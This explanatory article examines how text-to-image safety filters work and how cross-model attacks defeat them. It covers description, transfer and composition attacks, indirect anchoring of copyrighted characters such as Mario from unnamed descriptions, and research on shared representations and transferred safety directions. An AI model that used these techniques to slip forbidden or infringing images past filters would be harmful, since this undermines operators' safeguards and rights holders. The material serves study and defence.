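# Cross-model attacks on multimodal systems and the limits of single-model safety filters

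## How a text-to-image system and its filters work

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The companies that run these systems forbid some pictures, such as sexual images, gore or copyrighted characters. They enforce the ban partly with safety filters, which are programs that check the prompt before the picture is generated or check the picture afterward. A cross-model attack is an attempt to get forbidden content by using what two or more models do or have in common. Often one of the models is a chatbot that writes the prompt for the image model.

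Filters fail against such attacks in two ways that people often confuse. A filter may misclassify evidence it receives, which better training could help with. It may also never receive the evidence, and no amount of training on the same input will fix that. Telling these failures apart requires knowing what each part of the system handles, and the easiest way to learn that is to follow one harmless prompt from start to finish.

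### From prompt to embeddings

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, gives the example prompt "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". In the sample code, this prompt goes first to a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, which calls the image generator as a tool. A language model used this way can rewrite the prompt before passing it on, adding a setting or style that the user left out. Developers can also skip the language model and send a prompt straight to the generator. If the prompt is rewritten, a filter that checks only the user's original wording does not check the version the generator receives.

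Next, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. To compare whole prompts, researchers often average the token embeddings into one, as in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026).

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends on how nearly they point in the same direction:

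cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The text "an otter in a scarf" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a photograph of an otter has (1, 2, 2), and a photograph of a lorry has (−2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, because the squares add up to 9. The text and the otter photograph score (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89. The text and the lorry photograph score (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9, which is 0.

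Text and image embeddings can be compared in this way only if they use the same coordinates, and embeddings from separately trained encoders do not. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) therefore trains a text encoder and an image encoder together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP's developers collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet and trained the encoders on batches of them. A batch of four pairs, for example, gives sixteen possible combinations of image and caption, of which four are correct. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of those four and lower the scores of the other twelve. The developers found this method four times as efficient as training a model to predict the caption's words.

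CLIP can then sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on, by comparing a picture's embedding with the embedding of each candidate label. The same comparison can filter pictures with little compute, by flagging any that score above some threshold against "an otter". The safety checker of Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight generator, works roughly this way. The threshold must be set carefully, because real scores are much lower than those in the toy example. Poppi and colleagues measured the similarity between ordinary captions and the pictures that four current generators made from them, and found averages between 0.31 and 0.33.

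### From embeddings to a picture

Most open-weight generators draw by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to undo the damage, with the embeddings of each picture's caption as an extra input. To draw something new, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The embeddings of the cat-and-otter prompt enter at every step and push the result towards pictures with a tabby, an otter and an orange scarf. The number of steps is adjustable: Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) shows the same designs after 6, 20 and 50 steps, with lettering and detail improving as the wait grows. (FLUX.2 uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion that also travels from noise to picture.)

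The network usually works on a compressed version of the image. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical design in which a language model encodes the request, a transformer removes noise from the compressed image, and an autoencoder turns the result back into pixels.

The drawing network receives embeddings, not words, so a concept can appear in the picture whenever the embeddings point to it, even if the prompt doesn't name it. The starting noise also differs from run to run, so one prompt can yield many pictures, and an output filter may block some and pass others.

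### How the text encoder has changed

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, used only CLIP's text encoder. Black Forest Labs released Flux.1 in 2024 with two encoders. Poppi and colleagues list them as CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. Since then, developers have turned to the kind of model that runs chatbots. Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. FLUX.2 uses a Mistral vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a smaller generator whose encoder is Qwen3-4B, a text-only language model.

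*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL: its text and image representations already match, it has kept its skill with language, and it accepts pictures, which makes image editing possible. The model serves only as an encoder here and does not hold a conversation. In Qwen's editing system, the instruction and the source image pass once through the model's 28 layers, and the numbers from the last layer go to the drawing network (*Analysis-by-Proxy*, 2026).

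A stronger encoder does not automatically make a generator follow prompts better. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes training four versions of one generator from scratch on identical data, pairing each of two encoders, the text-only umT5 and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, with each of two ways of feeding in the embeddings. In cross-attention, the drawing network receives the text through separate connections. With in-context injection, text and image tokens sit in one sequence. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.52 with cross-attention, below umT5's 67.30. With in-context injection it scored 68.50, about half a point above umT5 using the same method. The way the embeddings were fed in therefore mattered more than the choice of encoder, at least on this test, which measures how well the generator follows explicit instructions and not how much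 information the encoder holds about, say, film characters. Attackers may now find that the encoder inside an open generator is closely related to a chatbot that anyone can question. Showing that the two share concepts would require separate evidence.

Much less is public about the leading commercial systems. OpenAI announced its newest, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026). Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that developers can set how much the model plans a scene before generating it, so the system may do a lot of processing between receiving the prompt and starting the image.

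OpenAI has not always used diffusion with a separate encoder. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in the GPT-4o language model, and its developer guide says that GPT Image models before version 2 first produced special image tokens. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the September 2026 release, gives the sources of the training data but not the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3 Flash that takes in and produces both text and images, and mentions no separate text encoder. Findings about CLIP or Qwen encoders therefore apply directly to open-weight generators but only by analogy to these products.

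### The blocking rule

The filters fit into a short rule. Let x be the prompt and G(x) the picture that the generator draws from it. The prompt filter F gives F(x) = 1 if it flags the prompt and 0 if it does not, and the output filter H does the same for a picture. Then:

- if F(x) = 1 or H(G(x)) = 1, the system blocks x;
- otherwise, it returns G(x).

The cat and the otter pass both tests. If an operator banned otters, a simple word list would be enough to give F(x) = 1, and the system would not have to generate the picture. The output filter H takes more compute because it can run only after the picture is generated, but it examines what the user would receive. F and H are both single-component filters, since F checks only the prompt and H only the picture.

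According to OpenAI's developer guide, all prompts and generated images go through filters. When a request is blocked, the error message gives the stage, input or output, though in rare cases the stage is listed as unknown. Developers can also choose a less strict filter setting.

The system card for Images 2.5 describes more checks than the rule includes. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the generator. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, then checks all text and images that enter the generator and the picture it produces. OpenAI also mentions a combined analysis of input images and prompts to catch malicious edits. This is a joint filter, which judges several parts of an interaction together. The rule therefore models the simplest case, which is useful for showing what a system without joint filters leaves unchecked.

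### Three kinds of cross-model attack

Suppose an operator allows pictures of cats and of otters but forbids any that show both. A user can get around the ban in at least three ways that involve more than one model.

In a **description attack**, a user might ask a chatbot to describe an otter without naming it. The chatbot describes a sleek brown swimmer with whiskers and webbed feet, and the user asks the image generator for a tabby hugging an animal that fits this description. The prompt filter detects a cat but no otter, yet the generator draws both. Indirect anchoring occurs when general words produce a specific concept without naming it, and a description attack uses this effect deliberately.

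In a **transfer attack**, the user prepares an input against one model and then uses it on another. Someone might run an open-weight generator on their own computer, find a wording that produces the cat and the otter together, and submit the same wording to a commercial service. This works only to the extent that the two systems respond similarly to the same input.

In a **composition attack**, the user splits the task between models. One model draws a tabby with its arms open, and a second draws an otter in an orange scarf. Neither picture is forbidden, and the user joins them in an ordinary photo editor.

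After a successful description attack, the otter is plainly visible in G(x), so an output filter that passes the picture has misclassified it. In the composition attack, F and H correctly return 0 for both halves, and the forbidden picture exists only on the user's computer, where no filter examines it. A transfer attack may or may not involve a filter error, depending on what the user transfers. The categories overlap, since a user can test a description on an open model before trying it on a closed one.

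An ordinary jailbreak needs only one model. The user gets that model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a play. A jailbreak becomes part of a transfer attack when someone develops it on one model to use it on another. In the description attack, a chatbot that describes an otter has broken no rule, and a generator that draws an otter from that description is working as its developers intended. The description attack is a practical problem for commercial services when a copyrighted character takes the otter's place.

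### Attack success and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce forbidden content, as judged by a stated detector or by people. False-positive rate is the share of permitted items that a filter or detector wrongly flags. Both rates depend heavily on the detector.

Poppi and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, through four generators without added protection. They counted an attempt as a success if either of two detectors flagged the picture. NudeNet checks for sexual content, and Q16 checks for violence, gore and other disturbing material. Success rates ranged from 28.6% for Flux.1-dev to 38.4% for Qwen-Image. Counting a flag from either detector can only raise the rate. If one detector flags 20 pictures in 100, the other flags 15, and 5 of those pictures are flagged by both, the success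 rate is 30%, compared with 5% if both must agree. The rule also counts both detectors' false alarms. A picture of a copyrighted character would normally count as a failure under either rule, because neither detector is designed to detect one.

False alarms distort low success rates most. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. If 10% of the pictures are forbidden, it flags 13.5% of them all (9% correctly and 4.5% by mistake). If only 1% are forbidden, it still flags almost 6%. A researcher who uses the same detector as both output filter and judge will make the opposite error and measure a success rate of zero, however many forbidden pictures get through.

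This is a reason to be careful with the low figures that companies publish. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had written to provoke violations. On the more precise model, Sunburst, 1.09% of attempts ended with an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. The figure was 1.41% for the faster model, Flare, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The 1.09% also can't be compared with the roughly 30% from I2P, because the prompts and judges differ and OpenAI tested a whole system with its filters on. The card also gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests.

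OpenAI (2025) published rates of both policy violations and wrongful refusals for GPT-4o's image generator, from a test that replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, violations occurred in 4.5% of cases and wrongful refusals in 5.9%. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

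## What it means for a language model and an image model to share a concept

The description attack on the otter ban works because a chatbot and an image generator both associate whiskers, webbed feet and sleek brown fur with the same animal. Saying that the two models share the concept of an otter can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for the others.

The models may have learned from overlapping material. For example, a chatbot may be trained on the text of web pages about otters, and an image generator on captioned photographs from the same pages. To establish this, a researcher could search both training sets, or train two copies of a generator, one without the otter captions, and compare what they draw from the same description. Outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial system, but they can ask the chatbot for a description and see whether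 the generator draws an otter from it. If it does, both models have learned the association, though outsiders still can't tell where they learned it.

A language model and an image model may contain the same component. Their published designs can confirm this, as can comparing their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if both models are open. Qwen-Image, for example, contains Qwen2.5-VL, so anyone who chats with Qwen2.5-VL is questioning part of the image model. A shared brand name is much weaker evidence. Z-Image's encoder is Qwen3-4B, which is a different model from the newer Qwen3.5-9B, although both come from the same developer. Even an identical encoder does not guarantee identical abilities, because the drawing network must also have learned, for example, to draw an otter when it receives the embeddings for one.

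A language model and an image model with no parts in common may still arrange concepts in a similar geometry, with otters close to beavers and far from lorries in both. The coordinates need not match, since one arrangement may be a rotated copy of the other. Researchers can measure whether the same items are close together in both models and compare the result with chance. For a more demanding test, they can fit a simple map from one model's embeddings to the other's on some concepts and check whether it works on the rest. In a version called model stitching, they use such a map to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, then check whether the combined network still does its job.

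Two models can develop similar geometry just because their training data overlaps. If both learn from the same captions, both will probably represent otters and rivers close together. A geometric match therefore doesn't show that the models would have developed it from unrelated data.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about similar geometry. It proposes that neural networks, even those trained on different modalities (types of data, such as text and images), are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied tasks. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events they record are the objects.

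Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' internal representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which keeps large networks from learning needlessly different representations.

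They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Consider a model that learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. Under their assumptions, training makes the dot product of two embeddings (the sum that forms the top of the cosine fraction) equal to

log [ P(a given b) / P(a) ] + a constant

If otters appear in 1% of all scenes but in 8% of river scenes, the ratio is 8, and the dot product for "otter" and "river" is log 8 plus the constant. If each scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither loses any information, the ratio is the same for photographs as for captions. A model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on captions would then learn the same dot products, and so the same geometry.

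Real captions omit most of what a photograph contains, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits the argument. They also ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a weaker version of the argument, they expect that two models can align only up to the information their inputs share.

The claim that embeddings align geometrically across modalities is separable from the Platonic claim that they converge on a representation of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the first claim but calls the second unmotivated, partly because it is unclear what the representations are supposed to converge on. Only the first claim matters for the safety of image generators.

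### Measuring similarity with nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured geometry with mutual nearest neighbours. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and listed the k closest items to each picture and to each caption. For item i, the score is

sᵢ = (number of items on both lists) / k

and the overall score is the average over all items. The method never compares a picture's embedding with a caption's, so the two models can use different coordinates and even embeddings of different lengths.

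This invented example uses five captioned pictures and k = 2. The captions of the beaver and the lorry both mention logs, and those of the cat and the bus both mention a seat.

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | beaver, cat | beaver, cat | 1 |
| Beaver | otter, cat | otter, lorry | 0.5 |
| Cat | otter, beaver | otter, bus | 0.5 |
| Lorry | bus, cat | bus, beaver | 0.5 |
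| Bus | lorry, otter | lorry, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Each list holds two of the four other items, so two random lists would share half their entries on average. In general, the chance level for n items and lists of length k is k / (n − 1). The original experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so its chance level was just under 0.01.

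In that experiment, language models that were better at predicting text also agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models.

### How much of the similarity holds up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size can inflate measured similarity. Some measures compare the whole pattern of distances at once, and the score expected by chance rises with the length of the embeddings, so wide models look alike even when their embeddings are independent. Depth can also inflate similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons. A model with 30 layers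 and one with 40 give 1,200 comparisons.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly pairing the pictures with random captions and measuring how high the similarity scores got by chance. When they also repeated the search for the best layer on the shuffled pairs, the convergence in whole-pattern measures largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in both models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

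In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned how fine-grained the surviving agreement is. In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the ten nearest to an otter make up about 1% of the collection and may include any furry animal, because nothing closer is available. Two models can therefore agree without making the same fine distinctions. To test this, they enlarged the collection while still comparing only the ten nearest neighbours. The agreement score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million.

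A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which at that size is less than one in a million. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the sharp drop, because pairs of models from the same modality kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way. When k grew with the collection to cover 1% of it each time, agreement between language and vision models stayed stable. Their groupings match at the level of broad categories but differ in the details. In a large collection, a vision model might place a photo of an otter next to photos of other otters in the same pose, while a language model places the photo's caption next to captions about the same river.

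More detailed captions closed only part of this gap. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the gains stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. On a measure dominated by the broadest differences, language and vision models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other. On a measure that ranks all the distances, the figure was only 51–58%. Koepke and colleagues see the broad agreement as what one would expect from models trained on overlapping internet data.

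In a further check of the original trend on 55 language models, newer models that did better on reasoning tests agreed with DINOv2 less than the trend predicted. Their agreement appeared to level off.

In October, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) claimed to turn the hypothesis into a theorem. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by giving similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, while a second rule stops it from giving everything the same embedding. The theorem depends on which views are paired. If a text model trains on pairs of captions, an image model trains on pairs of photographs, and both sets of pairs link the same situations, then the two models solve the same mathematical problem in different coordinates. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, the models' embeddings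 must be rotated copies of each other.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, that every caption or photograph fully determines its state, and that training reaches the best possible solution. When the two models' pairs differ, a second theorem limits how far apart the embeddings can be.

The main theorem does not cover chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token. Balestriero and LeCun show that this resembles a JEPA whose two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation. Those views share an author's wording as well as a subject, so part of the model's embedding represents wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph. The argument is informal for chatbots, and it predicts only partial alignment with image models.

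The experimental results are consistent with that prediction. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 against DINOv2. The much larger language models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B scored 0.154 and 0.151, and a next-token model trained on the same texts as the JEPA scored 0.111. Even at the best score, fewer than two neighbours in ten match. One JEPA training run with a different setting scored only 0.121, and all four runs averaged 0.168. It's also debatable whether the JEPA was trained independently of images, since most of its training captions came from a captioning model that processes pictures with CLIP, and visual information could have reached the JEPA through those captions.

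Two models can have something usable in common even when their neighbour score is low. Balestriero and LeCun paired Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with DINOv2 and got a score of 0.098 on a set of everyday photographs. They then fitted one rotation on 30,000 captioned pictures. With it, the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 candidates for 24% of the test pictures, compared with 0.1% by chance.

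*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) retested the disputed trend with 21 language models and several collections of captions. On DOCCI, whose captions are long and carefully written by people, models with better scores on a general-knowledge test agreed more with the vision model DINOv3 (correlation 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to about a tenth of their length. It was 0.46 on the noisier Wikipedia captions and 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance, on a collection of short machine-written captions. Clean captions thus seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant relationship with agreement, even on DOCCI.

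Better captions also raised the scores. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.143 on the Wikipedia pairs but just over 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a collection with short human-written captions. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. Some separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP's jointly trained encoders, so the neighbour score measures something different from the ability to match a picture with its caption.

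These results conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs with k = 10, so their scores measure the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found. The trend among newer models depends on which captions are used and how ability is tested. Both studies found a gap between modalities, and nobody has shown that it closes with scale.

Similarity scores also can't establish what an embedding represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, from the philosophy of mind, to machine learning. If some internal state occurs whenever a model processes an otter, and sometimes when it processes a beaver at dusk, correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents otters or "otters or beavers at dusk". The paper proposes studying what representations do in a task. One way is to change a representation and observe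 the result.

### Moving a safety direction between models

Poppi and colleagues computed a safety direction inside a language model and used it in an image generator. A safety direction is a vector that points from unsafe content towards safe content. With Meta's Llama 3.1-8B as the language model, the procedure had four steps.

1. They gave Llama 1,000 pairs of prompts covering six categories of unsafe content. The prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse lying there. They averaged the token embeddings of each prompt, subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The result is the safety direction in Llama's coordinates, v.

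2. They gave 27,000 harmless texts, from Wikipedia articles and photograph captions, both to Llama and to the generator's text encoder. From most of these they fitted a map T that converts Llama's embeddings into the encoder's. No unsafe text passed through the generator's encoder at this stage.

3. They applied T to v and adjusted the length of the result. If embeddings of the harmless texts are typically twice as long in the encoder as in Llama, the mapped direction becomes twice as long as v.

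4. When the generator received a new prompt, they added the mapped direction w to every token embedding h from its text encoder. The drawing network then received h + αw, where α sets the strength.

For example, suppose a safe prompt has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 2) in Llama and its unsafe partner has (1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). If the encoder's embeddings of the harmless texts are Llama's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, the same rotation maps this direction to (1, 2). If the encoder's embeddings are also twice as long, the mapped direction is (2, 4).

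Poppi and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The SVD map, named after singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation that produces it, is the most rigid. It can rotate or reflect the arrangement but can't stretch it, apart from adjustments when the two embeddings have different lengths. The ridge map can also stretch and skew it, and the third map, a small neural network, can bend it. The neural network did no better overall than the ridge map, which suggests that most of what transfers is linear.

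With the rigid map, the share of I2P prompts that led Flux1-Schnell, a fast version of Flux.1, to produce a picture flagged as unsafe fell from 30.7% to 3.8%. A direction computed from unsafe prompts in the generator's own encoder lowered it only to 8.5%.

### Testing the safety result

Adding any large vector to a prompt's embeddings might spoil the picture, and a spoiled picture may contain nothing for a detector to flag. Poppi and colleagues therefore also added a random vector. They measured image quality with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of reference pictures and is lower when quality is better. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe pictures and then the FID.

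| Added vector | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 29.2 | 28.6% / 34.5 | 38.4% / 31.5 | 30.4% / 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% / 31.8 | 29.9% / 36.6 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 45.8 |
| From the generator's own encoder | 8.5% / 35.3 | 9.6% / 43.5 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 9.1% / 42.1 |
| From Llama, ridge map | 11.0% / 35.5 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 10.5% / 42.2 |
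| From Llama, SVD map | 3.8% / 34.4 | 3.5% / 49.1 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 |

The random vector did almost nothing on the two Flux models, so the safety direction clearly mattered there. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image, the random vector removed more than 40% of the unsafe pictures, even though it carried no information about safety. Disturbing the embeddings therefore accounts for part of the reduction on those two generators, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the safety direction.

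A fairer test compares vectors that reduce image quality by similar amounts. On Qwen-Image, the random vector and the SVD direction had nearly the same FID (about 42 and 43), but the random vector left 22.2% of pictures unsafe and the SVD direction left 8.7%. The ridge direction beat the random vector on both safety and quality on Qwen-Image and Z-Image. So the transferred direction carries information about unsafe content, even where the random vector also helped. However, the results include only one random-vector figure per generator, so it is unclear how much that figure would vary between random vectors.

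The near-perfect result on Z-Image deserves the least weight because the SVD direction raised FID from 31.7 to 73.5 and lowered the average similarity between captions and pictures from 0.319 to 0.249. A generator that had become safe by following its prompts less closely would be hard to sell. The strongest evidence in the table for a direction that is both safe and usable comes from Flux1-Schnell, where the SVD direction produced far fewer unsafe pictures than the generator's own direction at almost the same FID.

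Poppi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts from another collection, MMA-Diffusion. On Flux1-Dev, the SVD direction from Llama cut the share of unsafe images from 21.1% to 2.0%, while the share with the random vector was 21.8%. On the video generator Wan2.2, subtracting the direction made about 75% of videos unsafe, compared with about 7% when the researchers added it at a higher strength. Damage to the embeddings alone would not explain this difference, since subtracting a vector disturbs them too.

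Comparing source models also helps to separate the effect of similar geometry from that of a common component, which the transfer did not require. Qwen-Image is one of the two generators with Qwen encoders, yet Llama's SVD direction worked about as well on it as Qwen3.5-9B's, leaving 8.7% of its pictures unsafe compared with 9.0%. Llama also worked well on Flux.1, whose steered encoder, T5-XXL, comes from a different developer. All these language models may still have been trained on much of the same web text, which the experiment did not control for.

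The evidence is thinner for copyrighted material. Poppi and colleagues built directions for 12 brands and 8 public figures by replacing general words in captions with names, using 50 caption pairs for each target. They show example pictures from Flux1-Schnell in which the brand or person has disappeared and most of the scene remains, but they report no success rates. Because the directions come from captions that contain the name, these examples don't show whether the method would work on a description that leaves it out.

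### How much this shows about the part that draws

The intervention takes place entirely in the text encoder. On Flux.1 and Z-Image, the steered encoder is a text-only language model, so Poppi and colleagues found a map between two language models. Qwen-Image's encoder can also process images, but here it received only text prompts. Koepke and colleagues found that models of the same modality agree much more closely than language and vision models do, so a successful map between language models is less surprising than the phrase "from a language model to an image generator" suggests.

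When the mapped direction made a prompt's embeddings resemble those of a milder prompt, the drawing network produced a milder picture. This shows that the drawing network responds to the changed text embeddings, but not whether its own internal features have a geometry like Llama's. On Flux.1, the second text encoder, CLIP, was not steered, so some information about the original request still reached the drawing network.

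A direct test would use harmless examples to fit a map from the language model to the drawing network's internal features, then change those features while leaving the prompt's embeddings unchanged. Poppi and colleagues caution that their method is not guaranteed to remove every unsafe mechanism in the generator. The experiments on the Platonic hypothesis don't provide this test either, since they compared language models with vision encoders such as DINOv2, which turn pictures into embeddings and do not draw.

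### The kind of sharing a description attack needs

In a description attack, only text passes from the chatbot to the generator, so the two models don't need matching embedding geometry or a common component. Even a person with a field guide to mammals could write the same description of an otter.

The attack requires both models to have learned the same link between words and appearance. The chatbot must describe the otter without naming it, and the generator must turn that description into an image of an otter. Overlapping text and captions are the most common source of such a link. The models can learn it from different documents. For example, the chatbot may have learned about webbed feet from an encyclopedia and the generator from captions on wildlife photographs.

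This is much easier to achieve than the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis predicts. Huh and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on text and one trained only on pictures would arrive at the same geometry, but an image generator trains on captioned pictures, so it learns directly how words relate to appearance. Low neighbour scores between chatbots and DINOv2 therefore don't make description attacks unlikely. Nor would high scores show that the attacks work, especially for a copyrighted character, where the picture must show that character and not merely a similar one. The generator's training captions are a better guide to whether an attack will work.

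A common component or similar geometry can still help an attacker. An attacker with a copy of the generator's text encoder can check how it represents a description before submitting that description. Similar geometry may matter more for transfer attacks that use strings no person would write. But switching to a text encoder unrelated to any chatbot would not stop description attacks if the new encoder could handle ordinary English.

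## How a description produces a concept it does not name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" are enough to make most image generators draw Nintendo's Mario. The term "indirect anchoring" comes from this study. Copyrighted characters suit this research because their appearance is fixed and recognisable, and because companies have a legal reason to stop their image generators from drawing them.

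### The copyrighted-character study

He et al. chose 50 famous characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. All six date from 2023 or early 2024. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, an open-weight model.

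The researchers asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, whether each picture showed any copyrighted character. Six of them labelled 200 pictures by hand, and GPT-4V matched their majority verdict on 82.5% of these. Because GPT-4V disagreed with them this often, a difference of two or three characters between experiments means little.

GPT-4 described each character's appearance in about 60 words without using the name. Playground v2.5 generated about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names and about 48% when prompted with the descriptions. In another experiment, the descriptions produced an average of 21 of the 50 characters (42%) over three runs.

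| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 |
| Name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced | 1 |
| Description of about 60 words | 21.0 |
| Five words that often share a caption with the name | 19.7 |

The misspelled names show how much the generator depends on exact spelling. A description is less sensitive to spelling because it spreads the information over many words.

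DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named a character, but some descriptions got past its safeguards and produced close likenesses. He et al. give examples of these images but no success rate, so the study shows only that the attack could work on that commercial system.

### Why a few ordinary words can be enough

Suppose that for every caption of a Mario picture in a generator's training data, there are 10,000 captions of other pictures. The odds that a random caption belongs to a picture of Mario are then 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a prompt contains five words, each ten times as common in Mario captions as in the rest. If the words are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 10:

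(1 / 10,000) × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10

No single word identifies Mario, and after three words the odds that the caption belongs to a picture of him are still only 1 to 10. With all five words, the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

A generator doesn't carry out this calculation, but its training rewards it for drawing the kind of picture that usually accompanies a caption. An ideal generator trained on these captions would draw Mario in about 91% of its attempts.

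The calculation assumes that, within each group of captions, the presence of one word doesn't change the chance of another. In real captions, one word can make another more or less likely. Captions that mention a plumber often mention overalls too, whoever the plumber is, so "overalls" adds little evidence once "plumber" is there. If two of the five words multiply the odds by 10 but the other three only by 2, the total factor is 800, which makes the odds 800 to 10,000 and lowers the probability to about 7%.

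Words can also be more informative together than apart. If "videogame" and "plumber" each multiplied the odds by 10 independently, together they would raise them to only 1 to 100. But few video games other than Mario's have a plumber, so captions of other pictures rarely contain both words. If the pair is 100,000 times as common in Mario captions as in other captions, these two words raise the odds as much as the five in the first example.

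Most diffusion systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the drawing network makes one prediction with the prompt, c, and one with an empty prompt, u. The system then uses

u + s(c − u)

where s is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 leaves the prompt's prediction unchanged, and He and colleagues used 3 for three of their generators. In an idealised account, a scale of 3 cubes the factor that the words contribute. Two independent words that together multiply the odds by 100 would then multiply them by a million, which turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into 100 to 1. Real generators follow this rule only loosely, but it helps to explain why they tend to draw the most typical picture for a prompt.

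### Evidence that the captions matter

In a description attack, a language model trained largely on text supplies the words, but the odds that they produce the character depend on the captions the image generator was trained on. He et al. compared the two kinds of source by ranking the words associated with each character. One ranking was based on how often a word appeared with the character's name in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images. Others were based on the same count in three text-only collections, or on the language model's own choice of the most relevant words.

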